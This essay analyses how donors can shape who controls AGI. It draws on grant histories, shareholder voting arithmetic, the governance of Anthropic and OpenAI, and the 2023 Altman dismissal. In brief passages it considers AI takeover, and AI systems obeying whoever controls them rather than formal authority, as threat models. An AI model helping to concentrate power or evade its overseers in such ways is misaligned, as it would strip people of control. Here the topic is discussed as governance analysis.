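In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and for a few days it was unclear who controlled roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, had been funding research on avoiding nuclear war since the 1980s. With its support, the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter and his colleagues were studying what would happen to the weapons if the Soviet Union broke up.

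That autumn, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using $1 billion of the defence budget to help the Soviet Union, but dropped the plan when Congress objected to foreign aid. On 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and other experts to meet Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. The senators then took their colleagues a narrower plan to secure and destroy weapons, which the Senate passed 86 to 8 on 25 November. The final law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million, nearly $1 billion in today's money.

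Carnegie's contribution is hard to estimate because its money funded a broad programme that included many other studies and meetings. If we assume the relevant part cost $5 million (about $12 million today), the government would have committed up to 80 times as much as Carnegie spent.

The causal evidence here is mostly testimony from Carter and William Perry, who was also at the meeting, in their 1999 book *Preventive Defense*. They had good reason to remember their own role as important, but the sequence of events supports their account. Congress had just rejected a broad aid plan, and within days the Senate passed one that focused on the danger Carter's team had analysed.

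But Nunn was already committed to the cause. He had visited Moscow just after the coup attempt and had proposed aid before Carter's study was finished. Without Carnegie, he might have found another way to pass a similar bill a few months later. The foundation probably deserves more credit for the plan's content and speed than for the decision to help at all.

Much of what the programme achieved lasted. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996, and the programme went on to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013, but that didn't restore the missiles and submarines the programme had already destroyed. Physical changes like these are less prone to the washing-out problem than a rule the next government can repeal.

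### A new research centre and the chip controls

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $55 million (about $70 million in today's money) over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy later added more than $40 million. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had led a research agency for the US intelligence services. He hired analysts to study subjects such as China's access to advanced computer chips.

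In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By then several people from CSET had worked in the White House. Matheny held a senior technology post there from 2021 to mid-2022. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, ran technology policy at the National Security Council. Saif Khan, CSET's main chip industry analyst, also joined the council's staff.

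The evidence for CSET's influence goes beyond timing, because people it had employed were in a position to affect the policy. But the public documents don't show that the government would have acted differently without CSET. Proving influence would take drafts or testimony showing that officials changed their plans because of CSET's research or people.

CSET may not have been decisive. In 2018, before CSET existed, American officials were pressing the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Matheny, Chhabra and Khan were also well qualified, and some of them might have worked in the White House without CSET.

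The rules only partly matched what CSET's analysts had recommended. In a 2020 paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Carrick Flynn argued for restricting the machines so that China would have to keep buying chips from democracies. The government restricted the machines but also cut China off from the most advanced chips.

The value of the grant depends heavily on how much credit CSET deserves for the controls. Suppose the controls cut the chance of the Chinese state dominating the world after AGI by one percentage point. If CSET made the controls 10 percentage points more likely, it reduced the chance of Chinese dominance by ten basis points, at about $7 million each. If it made them only half a percentage point more likely, each basis point cost $140 million. The controls might also make Chinese dominance more likely by pushing China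 to build its own chip industry, and they may not last. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip well above the limits set in 2022.

### Large and small failures

The Gates Foundation spent far more on improving American teaching. From 2009 to 2016, three school districts and four charter school organisations changed how they evaluated, paid and promoted teachers, in the hope that poor children would learn more. The project cost $575 million (roughly $800 million in today's money), of which the foundation paid about $212 million (roughly $300 million today).

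In its final evaluation, published in 2018, the research organisation RAND compared the schools with similar ones elsewhere and found that the project had not achieved its goals for test scores or graduation rates. The schools did adopt new ways of evaluating teachers but rated very few as poor. RAND also noted that other schools were making similar reforms at the time, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

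The foundation persuaded institutions to change their rules, but the result it cared about barely changed. Although this was an education project rather than an attempt to change who governs, a donor could likewise persuade AI companies to adopt safeguards against a coup without making a coup much less likely.

A smaller failure was Proposition 37, a 2012 California ballot measure that would have required labels on genetically modified food. Supporters spent about $9 million, or $13 million in today's money, while food and biotechnology companies spent about $46 million opposing it. In a September poll, 61% of voters were in favour. After weeks of advertising against the measure, it lost with 48.6% of the vote.

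The supporters had drafted the law, had public opinion on their side and were campaigning for a ballot measure, where voters are easier to persuade than in general elections. Their opponents were also persuasive and had five times as much money. In 2016 Congress required food companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients, but let them use a scannable code instead of words on the package. The law also overrode stricter state rules, so the campaigners eventually got less than they had wanted.

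| Case | Money at the time | In today's money | Evidence that the money changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' courses | $110,000 in early corporate gifts; total unknown | $600,000–900,000; perhaps $9 million in total | Strong for rulings in the first few years |
| Olin and law and economics | $70 million | About $150 million | Plausible history, no test of the whole programme |
| First Federalist Society conference | $15,000 | About $50,000 | Clear role in the start, little basis for crediting later success |
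| Carnegie and Soviet weapons | No separate total; $5 million assumed | $12 million on that assumption | Testimony and close timing |
| CSET and chip controls | $55 million at first | About $70 million | Access to decisions, but no proof of influence |
| Gates teaching project | $212 million from the foundation | About $300 million | Strong evidence that the project missed its goals |
| Proposition 37 | $9 million | About $13 million | The measure lost |

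### Why the successes can't give a success rate

The successes have several things in common. Carter's team had a workable proposal when the Senate needed one, and CSET had published detailed research on chips before the controls. The money usually supported capable people who already knew the institutions they wanted to change, or could train others who would work in them. Events outside the donors' control then created openings: a wave of new federal regulation for Manne, a failed coup for Carnegie, and growing rivalry with China for CSET. Olin and its allies also kept funding their work for decades.

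Some of the failed efforts had the same features as the successful ones, so these features don't guarantee success. The Proposition 37 campaign had a finished proposal and a receptive public. The Gates project had a detailed plan, willing partners and seven years of support. To find out whether patience improves a grant's chances, researchers would need to compare patient and impatient grants, including the ones that failed.

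Histories of philanthropy can't provide that comparison because writers have more reason to study a grant that seems to have changed the country than one that had little effect. If 10 of 100 grants succeeded, and historians wrote about 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, they would describe nine successes and four or five failures. Readers would see a success rate of about 67%, when the true rate was 10%. If only one grant in 100 succeeded, the same rates of coverage would produce an apparent success rate of about 15%.

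Nobody knows what share of failed grants historians record, so nobody can estimate the true failure rate from the histories. Books about failed grants select their cases too. *Great Philanthropic Mistakes* covers failures by several big foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation, which funded Carter's study. Its author later wrote an article in Philanthropy Daily praising the conservative legal movement.

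Short histories can make a person's career look smoother than it was. ProMarket reports that Manne's first attempt to bring economists and legal scholars together failed, though it laid some of the foundations for his later work. A donor who judged him by that attempt might have stopped funding him.

Counting only successes also makes political change look cheaper than it is. If grants like CSET's cost $70 million each and one in 20 succeeds, each success costs $1.4 billion on average. That figure could be too high, since some of the other 19 grants may do some good, but $70 million is clearly too low.

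A better study would start with every political grant that several foundations made in a given year, including those their annual reports no longer mention, and follow each for a decade. It would also examine what similar organisations did without the money. Even then, a few very large successes could dominate the result. Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in a 2011 essay, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, that donors should give more weight to advocates' skill than to the results of any one campaign, because political success depends so much on chance. That is sensible advice for choosing grants, but it doesn't show how often skilled advocates win.

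### If there are only a few years

The conservative legal movement is a poor model for a funder who expects AGI by 2030. Thirty-four years passed between the Yale conference and Trump's first list of potential Supreme Court justices. A student a donor supports in 2026 may not hold an important post for 20 years. The movement also had time to recover from mistakes, such as the ineffective law firms of the 1970s, while a funder with four years might get only one attempt.

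The faster cases are more relevant. CSET's grant came less than four years before the chip controls. The Senate passed the Nunn-Lugar plan six days after Hamburg's meeting, but the experts he brought had been working on nuclear weapons for years. A new funder can't build that experience quickly, but it can pay experienced people to draft laws, orders and treaty terms before a crisis.

Training officials can also be quick. The United States has roughly 860 federal trial and appeals judgeships, so reaching 40% of those judges would take about 14 courses of 25 people. At $15,000 a judge, that would cost around $5 million. Manne never ran more than about two basic courses a year, but a funder could run all 14 within a year if enough judges agreed to attend.

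None of these grants had to work against people in power who refused to cooperate. The judges Manne trained worked in a system where the losing side usually complied, but training judges doesn't guarantee that anyone will bring the right case in time or that a president will obey the ruling. The senators in 1991 could rely on the Pentagon to carry out the law, and on Russia and its neighbours to let American contractors in.

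## What shares, board seats and saved wealth can control

A funder who doubts that officials will act could try to get a say in the companies that may build AGI. Shares are attractive because the funder can sell them later and they usually come with votes. How much influence the votes give depends on how other shareholders behave and what the company's rules let shareholders decide.

### How a small bloc can win a vote

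In 1946 the geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out how often a small united group wins a vote. Suppose a company has n shareholders with one vote each, and each votes yes or no at random, independently of the others. The typical gap between the yes and no votes (the standard deviation) is √n votes. If another √n shareholders all vote yes, they lose only when the rest favor no by more than √n votes, so they win about 84% of the time.

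With a million shareholders, the typical gap is 1,000 votes, so a bloc of 1,000, or 0.1%, can often decide the result. A bloc of 2,000 wins about 98% of the time.

Real shareholders don't vote at random, and even a slight shared preference against the bloc's position can defeat it. If each of the million other shareholders has a 51% chance of voting no, the no side leads by 20,000 votes on average, and a bloc of 1,000 yes votes has almost no chance of winning. The bloc would need about 21,000 votes to get back to an 84% chance.

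Large funds that cast many votes at once have a similar effect. If 100 funds each hold 10,000 of the million votes and choose at random, the typical gap grows to 100,000 votes. A bloc of 1,000 votes would win 50.4% of the time, and it would take a bloc of 100,000 to win 84% of the time. Company rules can also give some shares extra votes. If one person's shares carry more than half the votes, a bloc of any size loses whenever that person disagrees.

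### How a tiny shareholder beat Exxon

A small shareholder can still win board seats by persuading large shareholders. In December 2020 a new investment firm called Engine No. 1 started a campaign to replace four directors of the oil company Exxon. The firm owned about 0.02% of the shares, worth roughly $40 million at the time. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of its four candidates to the 12-member board.

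Engine No. 1 won almost entirely on other shareholders' votes. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a fifth of Exxon, and each backed at least two of its candidates. Large public pension funds had already announced their support. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had no credible plan for a world that uses less oil and had wasted its investors' money. Its candidates had experience in the energy industry. Exxon had just lost $22 billion in a year, so shareholders who didn't care about the climate also had a reason to want new directors.

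According to press reports, the campaign cost about $12.5 million. That is cheap for a quarter of the seats on the board of one of the world's largest oil companies, but it isn't clear how much the new directors changed. In 2023, with all three still on the board, Exxon agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion.

Exxon gives every share one vote, and shareholders elect the whole board each year. A funder could try the same thing at any AI company with similar rules, but most of the companies closest to AGI have chosen different rules.

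### Buying into Anthropic

The only Anthropic shares the public can buy are Class A shares, which have one vote each. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express. The other 50.1% belong to a single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company called Founder LLC. The founders keep that percentage even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares.

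One percent of the Class A shares therefore carries about 0.5% of the general votes. Before the listing, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* put the company's value at about $1.4 trillion at the top of the expected price range, and 1% of that is $14 billion. One percent of the Class A shares costs less, because Amazon, Google and other partners hold much of the company in Class N shares, which normally can't vote. Financial Express reports that each founder kept roughly 240 million Class A shares, or 3.2% of the class, which implies a total of about 7.4 billion. At the listing price of $83, 1% of them cost about $6.1 billion. At the record price of $122.18 on 3 December, reported in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, they cost about $9 billion.

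At the listing price, a modest funder with $100 million could buy about 0.008% of Anthropic's general votes. Even someone who bought every Class A share, for more than $600 billion, couldn't outvote the founders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that the prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot swing a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

An Exxon-style campaign would therefore have to persuade the founders. Each of the seven has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, so any four of them decide. If they voted independently and at random, a given founder would cast the deciding vote about 31% of the time, when the other six split evenly. But the founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, so an outsider who won over one of them would probably gain less than that figure suggests.

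The founders will also keep this power if they give 80% of their equity to charity, as they have promised. Each may sell or donate 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing a vote in Founder LLC, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If all seven did so, they would own about a quarter of 1% of the company and still control most of the general votes.

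Anthropic has set aside shares for its public benefit fund, but the fund can't use them to influence the company. They are Class N shares, which normally turn into voting shares only when someone outside the company buys them.

### Who chooses Anthropic's board

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders and Class A shareholders elect the other three. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Because it chooses a majority, the general votes don't decide who controls the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, NDTV Profit notes, but it could replace the directors it chose with people who would.

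On paper, three trustees could therefore change who runs one of the world's leading AI companies. A funder can't buy a place among them, though, because the trustees choose their own successors. A director's power also depends little on shares. For example, the trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board in 2025. Later, a charitable fund he had set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing, which would have carried only about 0.02% of the general votes.

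Donors have had some indirect influence over who becomes a trustee. The first five included Paul Christiano, who had received a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015, and Jason Matheny, whom Open Philanthropy had funded to start CSET. The grants may have helped make them obvious candidates, but both were already well known in their fields. Both have since left the trust, whose current members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

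Shareholders, founders and employees can also limit the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the necessary majority would grow over time. In the 2026 prospectus, as thezvi reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get votes on such special matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who pledges shares therefore gains some influence over the company, which an outside donor who gives the same amount does not.

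These arrangements could last until AGI. The founders' special share starts to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, which thezvi expects to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. The Standard reports that when the share expires, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, so that outsiders can't replace all the directors at once.

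Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, all in Class N shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. They also supply much of its computing power, and Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. Anthropic would have to take seriously a threat from either company to withhold future capacity, and ordinary shareholders can't get that kind of influence by buying stock.

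### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint all of OpenAI's directors and remove them at any time. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave it this right separately from its 26% stake. In an ordinary company, a stake that size wouldn't give the Foundation control, and Microsoft held slightly more then, about 27%. Buying a larger stake than the Foundation's would not give an investor the right to appoint and remove directors.

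At the time of the restructuring, almost the same people sat on the Foundation's board and on the board of the company it was supposed to oversee. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so a donor can't buy control of it. A funder could lobby for more independent directors, or pay experts to monitor whether the Foundation uses its powers.

Outside pressure has affected OpenAI's structure before. OpenAI had planned to take control of the business away from its nonprofit, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk had objected to the plan. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the decision, but letters and legal advice cost very little compared with a stake in OpenAI.

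The arrangement may still change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### A board seat for $30 million

The clearest case of a donor cheaply gaining formal power over an AI company is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit research laboratory. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years, about $40 million in today's money, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the research it funded.

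A donor without close ties to OpenAI might not have got the board seat for $30 million. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

The grant's timing also helped. It made up nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has reportedly been seeking, $40 million would buy about 0.003% of the company and would not secure a board seat.

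Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, became a director later that year. In November 2023, four of the board's six members, including Toner, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them.

Her vote may not have been decisive. If she hadn't supported the dismissal, the other three would have been only half of the six-member board, but if her seat had been empty, they would have had a majority of three out of five. Someone else in the seat might have voted as she did. The grant helped give people worried about AI safety a place on the board, but that doesn't mean it caused the dismissal.

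The dismissal may not have been about safety either. A law firm that later investigated it for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly withheld information from the board, including about safety, which would have made it hard for directors to oversee him on any subject.

The board's dismissal of Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many held valuable equity, and a planned sale that would let them cash in some of it was in doubt. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff brought Altman back. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted against him, resigned from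 the board. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the employees' letter, also lost his seat.

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make the company work without him. They might have done better with a fuller explanation, an agreed successor and some support among the staff. A funder who wants a board seat to matter in a crisis should probably consider those things as well as the votes.

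OpenAI's employees could force the board to back down because the company needed their work. If AI systems did most of that work, as they might at a company with AGI, a threat to resign would be much weaker. The systems would keep following whoever controlled them, which might be the board or a chief executive who had arranged to control them instead. Formal power would then matter more if the systems were built to respect it, and hardly at all otherwise.

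### Better companies or a faster race

People worried about AI also invested early in other companies. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and he led the $124 million round in which Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares. Supporters and critics disagree about whether such investments made the companies safer or put more companies in the race to build AGI.

Supporters point to what Anthropic has done with the money. It had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. In September 2023 it published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for stronger models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has since restricted access to a model with powerful hacking skills. Anthropic also gave safety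 researchers who became unhappy at OpenAI another place to work. Jan Leike moved there within weeks of resigning from OpenAI in 2024, when he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Critics reply that each new safety-minded company has ended up competing with the last. Several of OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic was later founded by people who wanted an alternative to OpenAI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AGI, had probably done more than anyone else to speed it up, partly by helping DeepMind find funding. Altman has an interest in saying this about a critic, but investors did first hear about DeepMind through people who worried about AI. Thezvi takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company must get AI to improve itself or lose to its rivals, and that it won't slow down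 alone.

Tallinn has accepted part of the criticism. In 2023 he told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another one was also proliferation.

Both sides' arguments work only if the early money made a difference. OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. If it could have found $30 million elsewhere in 2017, Open Philanthropy's grant hardly sped up its research. The board seat was harder to replace, because Microsoft might not have given it to someone worried about safety. Anthropic's first round is a better example for either side, since few ordinary investors were paying for expensive AI research in 2021. By 2023 Google and Amazon were investing billions, and a safety-minded investor who added $100 million probably changed very little.

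Promises that came with early money have a mixed record. DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board when it bought the company. Google never said who was on it, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more legal independence without getting it. Tallinn's shares gave him some access to DeepMind while it was small, but he had no say once Google owned it.

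If a funder's early money helped Anthropic overtake a less careful company, it may have reduced the chance of an AI takeover, but it also increased the chance that seven founders and a handful of trustees end up controlling AGI. They may use that control better than a rival would, though owning shares doesn't let the funder check whether they will.

### Whether wealth keeps its power after AGI

A funder could also buy shares now and spend the proceeds after AGI. This might be the best plan if money buys more influence after AGI than before it. Rudolf Laine makes the strongest argument for this view in his December 2024 essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*.

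Laine starts with how hard it is to turn money into results today. A rich person who wants to cure a disease or win an argument has to find talented people, tell them apart from people who are only confident, and persuade them to work on it. The best often have their own goals and won't work on someone else's for any salary. AGI would remove this problem, because anyone with money could run more copies of a system known to be good at the job.

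At the same time, people without capital would lose their main source of power, their work. They could no longer strike, beat an established business by starting a cleverer one, or become rich through talent. Like Carvalho, Laine expects states to have less reason to treat them well. Whoever owned the capital when AGI arrived could then remain dominant for a very long time. Laine worries about a society in which early wealth determines everything, and he hopes that ambitious people will act while they still can. He does not conclude that everyone should simply save as much as possible.

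The argument depends on people being able to keep what they own. In its former investment terms, OpenAI warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 reply, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, that owning capital won't keep people in charge if AI systems manage it for them and understand it far better than they do. He compares the owners to European aristocrats, who kept their land and titles for a while as real power passed to merchants and industrialists.

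Governments can also take property directly. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Russia's richest man, was funding opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and the state soon broke up his oil company, Yukos. His money had bought him political influence only while the government tolerated it.

Democracies override owners too, usually with more restraint. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, because it feared that important technology and production would leave Europe. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all the shares under a temporary administrator. Nexperia makes cheap, basic chips, and a government that thought AGI threatened its survival would have a much stronger reason to set aside shareholders' rights.

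Saved wealth would therefore be most useful in the outcomes a donor has least reason to fear. If democracies share power and uphold property rights, a rich donor could pay for campaigns and research much as donors do now. If a head of state or a company's founders have seized power with the help of AI, they can decide whether to honor the donor's shares. After an AI takeover, the shares would almost certainly be worthless. If human influence fades gradually, the donor might stay rich for years without being able to change much.

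This weakens the case for waiting to spend. If there is a 25% chance that saved money will still buy political influence after AGI, each dollar would have to achieve four times as much in that case as it does today for waiting to break even. A funder who expects a lasting lock-in would need still more, since there may be nothing left to influence by the time the money is spent.

### How much of the world $1 billion is

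Anyone relying on saved wealth would compete with everyone else who has it. The bank UBS estimated the world's private wealth at roughly $470 trillion at the end of 2024. One billion dollars is about one part in 470,000 of that.

If each person's influence after AGI were exactly proportional to their wealth, for instance through the auction of star systems that MacAskill describes, a funder with $1 billion would get 0.02 of a basis point of the total. A full basis point would take about $47 billion, which is more than Cotra's deliberately cautious estimate of the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point.

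Growth helps only if the funder's wealth grows faster than the world's. If AI shares rise a hundredfold while total wealth rises tenfold, the funder's share of world wealth grows from about 0.0002% to 0.002%. The founders and large investors, who own far more of the same shares, would gain at the same rate. A funder who already has most of their money in AI shares is better placed than one who must buy them now, but faces a bigger loss if the AI boom collapses before AGI arrives.

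Influence may not be proportional to wealth. A few million dollars helped change how American judges ruled, while $205 million from Musk failed to win a Senate seat in Texas. But donors get large effects from small sums by finding good people and an opportunity, and in Laine's world anyone with money could hire AI systems to look for the same opportunities.

### Spreading the shares

A funder could try to spread ownership of AGI among many people, rather than trying to own enough of it to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version of this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home government, and people, funds and governments from around the world could buy shares in these companies.

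Bostrom compares wide shareholding with a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with an international laboratory like CERN. Foreigners would have no stake in a national project and good reason to race against it or sabotage it. Governments might take years to agree on an international one. Wide shareholding uses company law, courts and stock markets that already exist, so it could start sooner. Investors in rival countries would also lose money if their government attacked the leading company.

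Ownership would still be very unequal, because most people have little to invest. Bostrom answers that shares on the open market would still give more of the world a stake than a project belonging to one government would. Taxes and deliberate purchases on behalf of poorer countries could spread the benefits further, but such purchases would take a great deal of money. At Anthropic's listing price, $1 billion bought about 12 million shares, which is one for every 680 people on Earth, or 12 cents' worth per person.

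Anthropic's listing resembles part of Bostrom's proposal. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, put more than $4.5 billion into the company before the listing, according to Asianet Newsable, and foreign investors can now buy shares on the Nasdaq. These shareholders share in the profits but can't outvote the founders. If the companies in Bostrom's proposal had the same structure, wide ownership could make more people rich without making power less concentrated.

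Giving every share an equal vote would bring back Penrose's problem. If 100 million people each held one share, 10,000 of them voting together would win about 84% of the time when everyone else voted at random. With so many small holders, the large funds that voted on their behalf could become the real owners, as they nearly were at Exxon. Bostrom's proposal also relies on the company's home government to honour foreigners' shares after AGI has made the company more valuable, and more dangerous, than anything else in the country.

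A modest funder can't buy the world a meaningful stake, but it could pay lawyers to draft share rules that protect foreign and small investors, then try to persuade a company or government to adopt them. AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until next year. Its rules for new shareholders may therefore still be open to change.
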